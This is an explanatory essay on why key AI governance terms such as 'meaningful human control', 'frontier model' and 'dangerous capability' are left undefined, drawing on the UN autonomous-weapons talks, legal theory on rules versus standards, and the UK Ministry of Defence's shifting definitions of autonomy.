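# Why states, companies and legislators leave key AI safety terms undefined

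## What does it mean to leave a term undefined, and which terms are at issue?

A legislature that wants safer roads can set a limit of 50 km/h or require people to drive at an "appropriate" speed. Drivers know a numerical limit before they set out, and anyone with a radar gun can check whether they kept to it. If the law requires an "appropriate" speed, somebody has to decide, usually after the event, whether 70 km/h on that road in that rain was too fast. But that requirement also applies to a driver who does 45 km/h on black ice, which the 50 km/h limit would allow.

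A term is left undefined when the people who wrote it into a rule or promise leave its application to be settled later or by someone else. Rules and promises about artificial intelligence rely heavily on such terms, including "appropriate". Diplomats have argued for more than a decade over what counts as an "autonomous weapon", roughly a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and over whether people must keep "meaningful human control" of such weapons, meaning control that is more than nominal. AI companies promise special care with "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and with "dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Legislators have put similar terms into bills.

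### Vague words, ambiguous words and chosen openness

Philosophers mostly agree that borderline cases are what make a term vague, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*. "Severe harm" is vague. A thousand deaths are severe and a lost afternoon's work is not, but a two-day power cut in a small town is a borderline case, and more facts about the power cut would not settle whether it is severe. A term can be broad without being vague. For example, "any aircraft" covers a great deal but has few borderline cases.

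A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. "Human control" of a weapon can mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person sets the limits of a mission and then lets the machine run. On the last day of UN expert talks in September 2026, Türkiye said it did not take references to control to require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Drafters can often reduce vagueness by adjusting a definition's boundary or adding examples, but to remove an ambiguity they have to choose one reading, and anyone who relied on another loses out.

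Lawyers describe the two speed laws as a rule and a standard. A rule fixes the line in advance, with a number or a list, while a standard states an aim, in words such as "reasonable", and leaves the line to whoever applies it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and a standard gets its content afterwards. Because its content is decided early, a rule tends to catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct.

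Montana's highway law once set a standard for speed, under which drivers could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead (Montana Code Annotated, *Speed restrictions*, 1997). In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the part that made a breach a crime, calling it "void for vagueness on its face". *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, a chapter built around an Ohio "reasonable speed" law from a 1917 case, defends this kind of wording, arguing that a standard guides people by directing them to work out what each situation calls for. Both positions can be right, because a word may guide drivers who want to comply well enough and still be a poor basis for a criminal conviction.

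The interpreter of an undefined term is whoever decides in practice what it covers. On a Montana road, that was first a police officer and later a judge. In AI governance, it may be a court or a regulator, but it may also be a state assessing its own weapons or a company assessing its own model. Such a state or company has a stake in the answer.

Two established phrases describe leaving a term open on purpose, and both use "ambiguity" loosely to include vagueness. Strategic ambiguity means leaving a term open for one's own benefit. Constructive ambiguity means leaving it open so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. A conference on weapons law in Geneva produced an example of constructive ambiguity in November 2026. Some states objected to the word "negotiate" in a decision about autonomous weapons, and the conference settled on "elaborate", as its president, Julien Thoni, explained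 in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Governments that want a treaty can treat elaboration as negotiation under another name, while those that don't can point out that they never agreed to negotiate. The word would also be strategically ambiguous for a government that mainly wanted to avoid committing itself.

### Five forms of an undefined term

The simplest way to leave a term undefined is to give no definition, but a text can also define a term and still leave its meaning open.

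1. There is no definition at all. After a decade of UN expert talks on autonomous weapons, the expert group had still not formally adopted one, as researchers at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI noted before the talks ended.
2. The text turns on an open adjective, such as "meaningful", "appropriate" or "severe". A November 2024 draft from the same talks, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises, included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. Ten months later delegates were still debating what that phrase meant, according to Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*.
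3. The definition is so narrow that nothing meets it. Suppose states banned only those autonomous weapons that no human being could ever switch off. Most armies could sign at once, since they have little use for a weapon they cannot stop, and probably none would have to cancel anything.
4. The definition refers to something that moves. Suppose a company promises to test any model "more capable than today's best". If "today" is the day of the promise, the wording soon covers nearly everything a leading company builds. If it is the day of each release, the company can launch a model just short of a rival's and owe nothing.
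5. The text leaves the definition to the party it binds. Russia took this position on weapons in September 2026. It called human control an important element in complying with the law, and wanted states to decide the "specific forms and methods" for themselves, as the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records.

These forms combine easily. For example, a rule can leave "appropriate" control undefined and also let each state judge what is appropriate.

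### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

Much of the argument over autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains general provisions, while its five protocols contain the restrictions on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Any party may propose a further protocol on a new category of weapon. The treaty had 128 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

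The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions. "Excessive" is open to interpretation, so military lawyers were working with open-ended standards long before AI became a concern.

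CCW states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames this practice for the lack of progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at that year's review conference.

The practice of deciding by consensus has a thin legal basis. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) provide only that the conference shall take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the convention, and they do not contain the word "consensus". In *Majorities, Not Consensus*, Rosert (2021), a peace researcher at the University of Hamburg, traces the practice to Article 8, which requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way they adopted the convention. They had adopted it in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN's legal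 office advised that this non-decision was not binding and that the conference could choose another procedure. Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority as a fallback, but states have kept consensus.

Governments blocked by a veto in the CCW have sometimes negotiated outside it, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). They can also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can act by a two-thirds majority. But SIPRI's researchers point out that an agreement on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the large military powers, and that many states may see the consensus requirement as an advantage. Rosert also grants that states are more likely to comply with norms they have all accepted.

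The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE) did the drafting. It grew out of informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and first met in 2017. By 2019 it had adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but its next round ended in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report. From 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) opens by saying that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could reopen a settled sentence until the talks ended. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report, which includes a working description of an autonomous weapon that it calls a "characterisation".

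Under consensus, every state can veto any word, and drafters can get around an objection by leaving the wording open or deleting it. During the last week of talks, some delegations refused "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. The Chair removed the paragraph, as he explained in the United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He also said there that he had replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" because they held "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". A layman may doubt that "material" is much more precise, but the Chair, who had the most influence over the draft, was trying, at least there, to make a term less ambiguous.

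### Company promises, statutes and orders

AI companies make voluntary commitments, some jointly at a government's request and others alone. The most detailed are safety frameworks, published policies in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level at which the company says it will add safeguards or stop. No legislature has to approve the policy. The company writes the threshold, usually runs the tests, and can revise the policy later, so it also decides what the threshold means unless it gives that role to someone else.

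Legislatures write statutes, and courts and regulators interpret them. The European Union's AI Act is the largest example so far, and American legislators have written many bills. When a definition changes between drafts of a bill, readers can compare the versions and sometimes find out who asked for the change. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it.

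Some legislators have looked for a number to put in place of words such as "powerful". The usual candidate is a compute threshold, a line that depends on how much calculation went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one basic step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes so many of these steps that the legal lines run to figures like 10^25. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would need about 12 days. (FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures a chip's speed. The thresholds concern the total.)

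A compute threshold is a rule in the same sense as the 50 km/h limit. A developer can estimate the total compute before training begins, and an inspector with access to the records can check it. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what people worry about. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can have quite different capabilities.

### Accountability, and the burden of proof

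Accountability exists when someone other than the actor can show that the actor broke a commitment and can attach a consequence to the breach. A campaign group may be able to prove that a company ignored its own published threshold but have no power to do more than say so. A court with ample power may be unable to establish that a commander's control of a weapon fell short of "appropriate". Undefined terms mostly make it harder to show a breach, though both conditions can still be met if a strict and independent interpreter decides what the term means.

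Critics often say that drafters left a term open deliberately. That is a claim about intentions, and it needs its own evidence. In 2023, CCW states gave the GGE a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, from the disarmament campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, said the mandate's caveats were "designed to give an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". It based this on the effect of the wording and the interests of governments that want to build these weapons. Both are relevant, but neither shows what the drafters intended. The convention had 126 parties that summer, each with a veto, and the caveat may have been the only wording to which none of them objected. Some governments may also have been unsure what kind of instrument would suit a technology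 that was still changing.

Later events have not settled the matter. The group did agree on a text under that mandate, so the agreement was more than an illusion. Austria welcomed the result but told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026 that important paragraphs had gone and that "a few delegations" had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute. This is better evidence than the wording alone because it points to specific acts by a few states. However, Austria did not name them, and its statement does not show whether they wanted a vaguer text or only a different one.

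## What does an actor gain by leaving a term open?

A delegation that changes a paragraph at the last minute, as Austria said a few did in September 2026, may be trying to keep a reluctant ally's support or to protect a weapons programme from the text. Research on legislatures, courts, elections and treaties describes several such motives. A government trying to keep an ally's support could still keep its promise in full, while one protecting a weapons programme probably means to avoid it.

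### Agreement among people who disagree

Suppose a bill needs the votes of two blocs of legislators. One bloc wants companies to test every large AI model before release, and the other wants tests only for models that already look dangerous. Writing either rule into the bill would lose the other bloc's votes. If the bill requires "appropriate" testing, both can vote for it, as long as each thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the later dispute over what "appropriate" means. A bloc that puts its chance at 60% will prefer the undefined term to a compromise that gives it half of what it wants. If both blocs are that confident, at least one is too optimistic, but neither has deceived the other.

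Nourse and Schacter (2002), in *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, interviewed sixteen counsels of the US Senate Judiciary Committee and two from the Senate's professional drafting office. They concluded that legislators care more about acting and reaching agreement than about the clear text that courts prize. The staff valued clarity too, but deadlines and compromises made some ambiguity inevitable. Eighteen people is a small sample, and the committee is unusual because nearly all its staff are lawyers and it has a reputation for drafting better than most. But if even these staff could not avoid ambiguity, lack of skill is unlikely to be the main cause.

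In 2011 and 2012, Gluck and Bressman put 171 questions to 137 congressional staff for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). Most were counsels, and they worked for 26 committees and the two chambers' drafting offices. Democrats employed 54 of them, Republicans employed 52, and the rest were nonpartisan. When asked what causes ambiguity in statutes, 99% accepted the need for consensus as a reason, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time and 91% a wish to delegate decisions to agencies.

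These percentages measure how many drafters recognise each reason, not how often it applies. Nearly everyone accepted all four, and two of them, complexity and lack of time, involve no strategy. The survey is therefore good evidence that drafters knowingly leave terms open, but no evidence that most open terms are deliberate. The respondents were also volunteers from a pool of roughly 650 counsels, and they tended to be older and to come from higher-ranked law schools than a comparison group.

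Drafters also leave terms open without noticing. American courts have had to decide what "student" and "percentile" mean, though few drafters would have expected those words to cause trouble. "No one uses a freaking dictionary," one respondent to Gluck and Bressman's survey said. Even when drafters leave a term open deliberately, the people voting for it may want it open for different reasons. Manning (2015) reviewed the survey and concluded that it does not remove an old doubt about whether a legislature has a single intention.

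Diplomats use the same technique. Byers, in *Still agreeing to disagree*, identifies five forms of constructive ambiguity in UN Security Council resolutions on the use of force, and argues that it is not a design weakness. One of his cases is Resolution 1441 of 2002, which warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it kept violating its obligations. The wording won the votes of all fifteen members without settling whether there could be a war. A few months later the United States and Britain cited it as authority to invade without another vote, and France and Russia denied that it gave any. Troitskiy, in *When is 'Enough' Enough?*, makes a similar case for ambiguity in the closing phase of negotiations. His examples include the Iran nuclear deal and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, which did not prevent a full-scale war.

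Vaguer wording brings in more signatories only in some cases. Kassab's *Agree to Disagree?* models environmental treaties among countries that differ in their capacity to carry them out. When most countries cluster towards one end of the scale, a more precise text tends to attract more of them. When capacities spread evenly from weak to strong, the treaty needs more ambiguity. The model also calls for more vagueness when countries put more weight on the risk of non-compliance. That makes sense, because a precise duty would expose a government to that risk if it is unsure whether its officials could deliver.

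### Credit without the cost

Vague wording can let an actor get credit for a promise immediately and put off the burden of keeping it. If a company promises not to release any model with "unacceptable" risks, newspapers can report the promise at once, but years may pass before anyone can show that a risk was unacceptable, if anyone ever can.

According to *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization*, voters expect ambitious promises and punish governing parties that break them, but parties in countries with very open economies have less power to deliver. Parties respond by making ambiguous promises, so that voters will find it harder to say a promise was broken.

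Whether a party gains from a vague promise depends on the audience. Voters who notice the vagueness could treat the promise as worth little, and the party would then gain nothing by making it. A vague promise works best on people who interpret it generously or read only the headline.

Evidence from climate policy fits a more innocent explanation. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* finds that, among all the pledges governments made under the Paris Agreement, the ambiguous ones were less ambitious than the precise ones. If governments mostly used vagueness to get credit for bold promises they did not mean to keep, we would expect the vague pledges to sound bolder. The article argues that governments promise less out of prudence when they cannot judge how much they will be able to do and fear the embarrassment of falling short. Democracies, where voters can punish governments,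 were more cautious than autocracies. These findings do not rule out the cynical motive in particular cases. Climate pledges also often contain a number that outsiders can check, which promises about AI mostly lack.

### Freedom to act later

An open term lets an actor delay a decision until it knows more, which can be useful even if no one else is watching. Suppose a company does not yet know whether protecting its next model from theft will cost $10 million or $100 million. If it commits to specific safeguards now, it may end up spending $100 million on protection the model turns out not to need. If it commits to "appropriate" safeguards, it can choose them later. That freedom is valuable whether the company is honest and wants to choose better safeguards or is dishonest and wants to avoid them altogether.

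Leaving a term open also saves the drafter work. Kaplow points out that rules usually cost more to create than standards, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. A drafter who chooses a standard therefore saves money, and other people pay most of the later costs. For example, a regulator might spend a million dollars working out a precise testing rule. If it instead requires "adequate testing", and a thousand companies each pay a lawyer 10,000 dollars to find out what that means, they spend ten million dollars in total. With only five companies, the total would be 50,000 dollars, and the standard would be cheaper overall. Very few companies build the most capable AI models, so this argument for standards has some force there.

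However, Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can find out cheaply what the rule requires of them.

### Passing the hard choice to someone else

Legislators often leave a term open because they want an agency or a court to fill it in. Sometimes the agency knows more. In Gluck and Bressman's survey of legislative staff, 99% said drafters intend agencies to settle the details of implementation, and 93% said the same of questions within an agency's expertise. Legislators may also want to avoid blame for an unpopular decision, but only a minority of the staff said drafters intend agencies to resolve the most contentious questions. The figure was 28% for major policy questions, which one respondent said "we try not to leave" to an agency, and 33% for questions of major political significance.

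Congressional staff have an obvious reason to say that Congress does its own job, but some admitted exceptions. "But sometimes you have to punt," one said. Still, their comments about particular agencies suggest that they think carefully about who will interpret an open term. Several said they write more precisely when they distrust the agency. One cited a 2008 consumer safety law, whose drafters left little ambiguity because they knew the agency had problems.

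Judges also use vague language, which is puzzling because earlier research had found that other officials are less likely to carry out vague judgments than clear ones. Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, built a game-theoretic model that yields two reasons. A court that is unsure which policy will work can leave the details to officials who know more, much as a legislature does. A court that expects officials to defy it can also use vague wording to hide the defiance. For example, if a court orders a government to close a prison "within a reasonable time" instead of by Friday, nobody can be sure whether the government has disobeyed, so the court does not look powerless. But the court loses the public pressure to comply that a clear deadline would have put on the government.

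The US Supreme Court's 1955 order to desegregate schools "with all deliberate speed" fits this pattern, whatever the justices intended. Southern officials delayed for years without missing a deadline, because the order set none.

An actor who leaves a choice to others cannot always control who makes it. One of the staff Gluck and Bressman interviewed said of presidents, "If you don't think about the next administration, you're a fool." At the time of those interviews, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Of the 137 staff, 58% said the doctrine played a role when they drafted. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, but judges now decide what a merely ambiguous statute means. They will therefore interpret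 some of the words that drafters left for agencies.

### Hiding capabilities from rivals

Negotiating over a precise line can give away information. Suppose rival states discuss a ban on weapons that hunt for targets for more than a set number of minutes without human contact. A state that fights hard against a limit of 30 minutes but readily accepts 60 reveals roughly what it has built. If the text uses the phrase "a limited period" instead, no state has to react to a number. A precise limit also makes inspection more likely, because it can be measured, and inspectors may see more than they need to for the measurement. Companies face a similar risk with competitors. If a company's threshold is a score on a published test, outsiders will ask for the score, and competitors will learn how good the model is.

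This motive is hard to document in a particular case, since a state that conceals a weapon will usually also conceal why it wanted the wording. Surveys of congressional staff don't help, because the staff have no weapons to conceal. But information is a central issue in arms control, and the arms control scholar Jane Vaynman studies agreements and the exchange of information together. Secrecy also has drawbacks, because a state that keeps its own capabilities vague learns less about its rivals' capabilities, and those rivals may assume the worst and build more.

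### The same word under different interpreters

All these gains depend on who will interpret the term. An example with numbers shows how much.

Suppose a law requires companies to take adequate care before they release a model. Adequate care costs 40, and the fine for a breach is 100. If the law says exactly what a company must do, the company will spend the 40 to avoid the fine.

Now suppose the law requires "appropriate" care, and an independent judge decides afterwards what was appropriate, so the company cannot be sure how much care is enough. If it spends 40, it has a 50% chance of the fine, and its expected total cost is 90. If it spends 60, the chance falls to 10% and the total to 70. If it spends nothing, assume the fine is certain, which makes the total 100. The cheapest of these choices is to spend 60, so the vague law produces more care than the precise one.

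Finally, the law could keep the word "appropriate" but let the company decide what it means. Someone may still manage to challenge a blatant case, so we can assume that a company that spends nothing has a 20% chance of paying the fine of 100. Its expected cost is 20. Spending 40 would cost twice that even if it removed the risk entirely, so the company spends nothing.

| Who draws the line | Total cost if it spends 0 | If it spends 40 | If it spends 60 | Cheapest choice |
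|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law, in advance | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| An independent judge, afterwards | 100 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| The company itself | 20 | at least 40 | at least 60 | 0 |

The wording is identical in the last two rows. A vague term can make a company more or less careful than a clear rule would, depending on who interprets it. The company prefers the clear rule when the judge interprets the term, because the rule costs it 40 instead of 70, but it prefers the vague term when it can interpret the term itself, because that costs it 20 instead of 40.

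An independent judge is not enough, though, because somebody also has to bring the cases. If most breaches never reached court, and a company that spent nothing had only a 60% chance of the fine, doing nothing would cost it 60, less than the total of 70 it would face if it spent 60.

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, sets out the general theory. In one of its examples, sparks from a railway's trains may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway chooses a level of risk, x. Taking more risk lets it run more trains or buy fewer spark arresters, which brings it a benefit B(x), but also imposes expected damage L(x) on the farmers. At the socially best level, one more unit of risk would benefit the railway exactly as much as it would harm the farmers. F(x) is the probability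 that a court will find the risk excessive, in which case the railway pays for all the damage. Its expected profit is therefore B(x) − F(x)L(x).

If the railway is at the socially best level and takes one more unit of risk, its profit changes by

(1 − F)L′ − F′L,

where L′ is the extra damage and F′ is the increase in the chance of losing in court. Say that total expected damage is 100, the chance of losing is 50%, and another unit of risk saves the railway 10 and adds 10 in damage. The railway expects to pay only half of the added damage, so it gains 5. But it has also made itself more likely to lose. If the chance rises by two percentage points, that costs it 2, and it comes out 3 ahead and takes too much risk. If the chance rises by eight points, that costs 8, and the railway does better by being more careful than is socially best.

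So an uncertain standard encourages extra care when that care greatly reduces the chance of a fine. In the example with the judge, spending an extra 20 cut that chance by 40 percentage points. A company that judges itself gains little from spending more, because it is already unlikely to be fined.

The effect of an uncertain standard also depends on the penalty. Calfee and Craswell show that if a violator pays only for the damage above the permitted level, an uncertain standard leads to too little care, never too much. A slight breach then costs almost nothing, so actors have little reason to stay well within the limit.

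Businesses often act as if someone else will decide what an unclear rule means. Law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov report in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that an accounting firm asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would pay higher taxes in exchange for clearer rules on tax planning. Three quarters said yes. Baker and Raskolnikov's explanation is that regulators tend to pursue the worst violations. Greater uncertainty makes it more likely that a violation will be a serious one, but a company that turns out to have complied by a wide margin gets no reward.

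Baker and Raskolnikov also found an exception that is relevant to proposals to license AI models. Uncertainty about the law helps a company that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator refuses close calls, and greater uncertainty raises the chance that a given plan will turn out to be clearly lawful. So companies may want vague terms even when someone else interprets them.

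Between states, the stronger party often decides what an open term means. *The strategic logic of international agreement design* (Sampson, 2016) starts from the conventional advice that a weak state should avoid ambiguous agreements with a much stronger partner, who can exploit the wording later. Weak states sign many such agreements anyway. They may have had no better offer, though an open term can also give the weaker party some leeway.

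### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that the company only compares costs and that a fine is the only penalty it faces. Real people may respond to vague rules differently, which is why researchers have run experiments on how they respond. The example also leaves out reputation. If customers and staff would punish a company that spent nothing on safety, at a further cost of 30, doing nothing would cost 50, and the company would spend the 40 instead, provided that this satisfied everyone. But outsiders have to find out what the company spent, and an undefined term makes it harder for them to say that it was too little.

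The example also leaves out politics. It treats the choice of interpreter as settled, but companies and governments fight over who gets that role. A company that is free to interpret its own promise may behave better than one would expect from the numbers, because a scandal could lead legislators to take that freedom away.

The example's largest omission for AI is probably that the technology changes. It assumes that 40 will always buy adequate care. If a law required a particular set of tests, a company could comply by passing them even after they had stopped detecting the dangers that mattered. A judge applying the word "appropriate" could ask for newer tests, if the judge knew they existed.

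## How can deliberate vagueness be told from honest uncertainty?

An actor with a motive for leaving a term vague may have left it vague for another reason. A company that would profit from a loose definition of "dangerous capability", for example, may also not know how to write a precise one. Anyone who alleges strategic ambiguity therefore has to show that the actor chose to be vague and had a motive for it, and has to rule out at least four innocent explanations.

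### Four innocent explanations

A term may be left undefined because the technology is changing too fast. One witness told a House of Lords committee that he or she agreed with the British government that a definition tied to particular technology would soon be redundant. The witness preferred to define an autonomous weapon by its function, as a system that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. That definition covers some air defences already on warships and even, in a rudimentary way, a mine. The pace of technology is therefore a good reason to avoid definitions that name a technique, but it doesn't justify rejecting a functional one.

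The concept may also be contested. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), found three approaches among states in 2017. Some looked at where the human sits in the chain of command, some at how capable the whole system is, and some at which tasks it performs alone. People can hold any of these views sincerely. "Autonomous" comes from the Greek for self-governing, and someone who takes that literally will deny that a machine with a programmer and a mission is autonomous. But DIIS also says that the definitions reflect states' capabilities and strategic interests, and Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, makes the same point about stakeholders in general. A disagreement about the concept can therefore be partly about who may build which systems.

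Drafters may also have left a term undefined because they ran out of time, as congressional staff readily admit. This explanation is fairly easy to check, because someone should define the term once they have a free month. If it is still undefined after ten years, lack of time is an implausible explanation.

Finally, a compromise can leave a gap that nobody planned. Suppose negotiators delete a definition from article 2 to satisfy one delegation, and on the last night a different group adds a duty to article 9 that uses the same word. The duty now contains an undefined term, though nobody decided that it should. A record of who asked for each change would show this, but many negotiations don't leave one.

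Evidence that a term was left undefined out of honest uncertainty does not always count against a strategic motive. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) describes the political scientist Sherry Zaks's distinction between rival hypotheses that exclude each other and "coincident" ones that can both be true. A minister may not know how to define a weapon and also be glad that nobody has defined it. In that case, it helps to ask whether she would have accepted a good definition if offered one.

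### How much each kind of evidence proves

Political scientists use process tracing to test rival causes of a single event against the details of how it happened. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient to establish an explanation. Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing adds little support. For example, a murder suspect who was abroad that night did not fire the gun, but being in town is only weak evidence of guilt. Finding the suspect with a recently fired gun is a smoking-gun test. It strongly supports guilt but doesn't prove it, and not finding the gun doesn't clear the suspect, who may have discarded it. Weaker clues are called straws in the wind. Evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others is rarely available in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, a resource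 on evaluation methods.

An admission of motive can be stronger evidence of deliberate vagueness than a benefit from it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government left a term undefined to serve itself. Suppose also that 95% of self-serving governments benefit from the gap, as do 70% of innocent ones. Learning that this government benefits raises the probability of a selfish motive only to 58%, while learning that it doesn't benefit lowers the probability to 14%. Now suppose that 20% of self-serving governments put their motive on record, and that 1% of innocent ones produce something that looks like such an admission. Finding an admission raises the probability from 50% to 95%, while searching and finding none lowers it only to 45%.

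Five kinds of evidence come up repeatedly in disputes over undefined terms.

| Evidence | What it counts against | What it leaves open | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor gains from the gap | Very little | Almost anyone gains from being free to decide later | Weak, but its absence is damaging |
| The actor rejected a precise wording | Oversight, and usually lack of time | The wording may have been bad | Strong on choice, weak on motive |
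| The actor defines the term precisely elsewhere | Inability to define it | A definition for a manual may not suit a treaty | Moderate |
| The gap opened late, at the actor's request | A gap nobody planned | The actor may have wanted something else from the change | Strong on who, weak on why |
| The actor's reasons are on record | Any innocent explanation, if the reasons admit the benefit | Public reasons can hide private ones | From very weak to very strong |

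The last row varies so much because officials choose their public reasons to suit an audience. Saying "the field is changing too quickly" carries no risk, so honest and dishonest officials will both say it. An official's statement that a definition would tie the government's hands is more informative, because someone with purely innocent reasons has little cause to invent it.

Rejecting a proposed definition is also stronger evidence of deliberate vagueness if the actor suggested no alternative. A delegation that wants the term defined but dislikes the wording will usually offer an amendment.

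### A British definition that no weapon met

Britain has left an unusually full record. Its Ministry of Defence first had a very demanding definition and later had none, and Parliament questioned the ministry about both positions.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". According to the note, such a system would in effect be self-aware and would need a human level of situational understanding. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met this definition. A machine that followed rules, however complex, counted as "automated", even if its manufacturer sold it as autonomous.

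The note gave innocent reasons for such a narrow definition. It said that no definition would satisfy every community and that its wording was as simple as possible. The date supports this account. Informal UN talks on autonomous weapons began only in 2014, after the note was written, so the drafters were not trying to escape a treaty that diplomats were already discussing. They did know that the distinction had legal and ethical implications, but that gave them as much reason to define the term carefully as to shape the definition to suit themselves.

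The UK Ministry of Defence kept the definition in 2017, when more depended on it. Its *JDP 0-30.2*, published two months before the first formal UN meeting, acknowledged that other countries used the terms differently, and said the British definitions mattered because they were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons" and to Britain's interpretation of international law. It also repeated a pledge that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. By the document's own account, the pledge gave up very little, since such systems did not exist, might never exist, and were unlikely to appeal to commanders or politicians.

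Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* objected that the definition pushed the problem far into the future. In the meantime, the country could develop weapons in which computers repeatedly chose the targets, as long as nobody claimed the computers "understood" anything. Article 36 is a British group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, so it had a stake in a broader definition, but its reading of the pledge is correct. Christian Enemark, a professor, read the pledge the same way in evidence to the Lords several years later. His *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* said the strict definition was "presumably" what the ministry had in mind when it gave its assurance.

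In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI called the government's definition "clearly out of step" with those used elsewhere and asked for it to be changed within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. Army Technology reported the committee's warning that without an agreed definition, Britain could be "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". The government replied, correctly, that the UN expert group had not agreed on a definition either, as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence* records. The lack of international agreement may have justified not adopting a new definition, but it was hardly a reason to keep an old one that few others shared. In November, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, complained that the government's policy was still to wait for the experts, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select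 Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

One piece of evidence from that year in the ministry's favour comes from its critics. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed a new ministry paper's treatment of autonomy as a matter of degree. It added that Britain would "probably" be prudent not to rush into a revised definition, since states still disagreed about how to write one, and would do better to explain what human control it thought necessary. Because this advice came from a group that wants the definition changed, honest uncertainty is a serious explanation for the delay.

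### From a narrow definition to none

The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine, and by 2023 it had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon. But ministers kept making the pledge about "fully autonomous" weapons.

In September 2023 a second Lords committee, the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, asked how the pledge fitted Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from incoming missiles and, in automatic mode, finds and fires at them itself. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, answered that Phalanx was not fully autonomous because it had a context of human involvement. Paul Lincoln, a senior official, added that people had designed how it would operate, and that a fully autonomous weapon would be one for which no human was accountable. The committee's report, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), records both answers. But people design every weapon,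 so if design counts as enough human involvement, no weapon is fully autonomous and Britain can keep its pledge whatever weapons it builds.

The exchange also weakens the idea that the ministry could not say what it meant, since its witnesses easily decided which side of the line Phalanx fell on.

*Proceed with Caution*, the committee's December 2023 report, offered two definitions. A "fully" autonomous system could, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous system had varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and interception. The first definition names no technology, so the ministry's worry that a narrow definition would quickly become outdated does not really apply to it. But it could have been awkward for ministers because it arguably covers Phalanx in automatic mode, depending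 on whether shooting down a missile counts as lethal force. If Phalanx is covered, Britain already owned a type of weapon it had promised never to develop.

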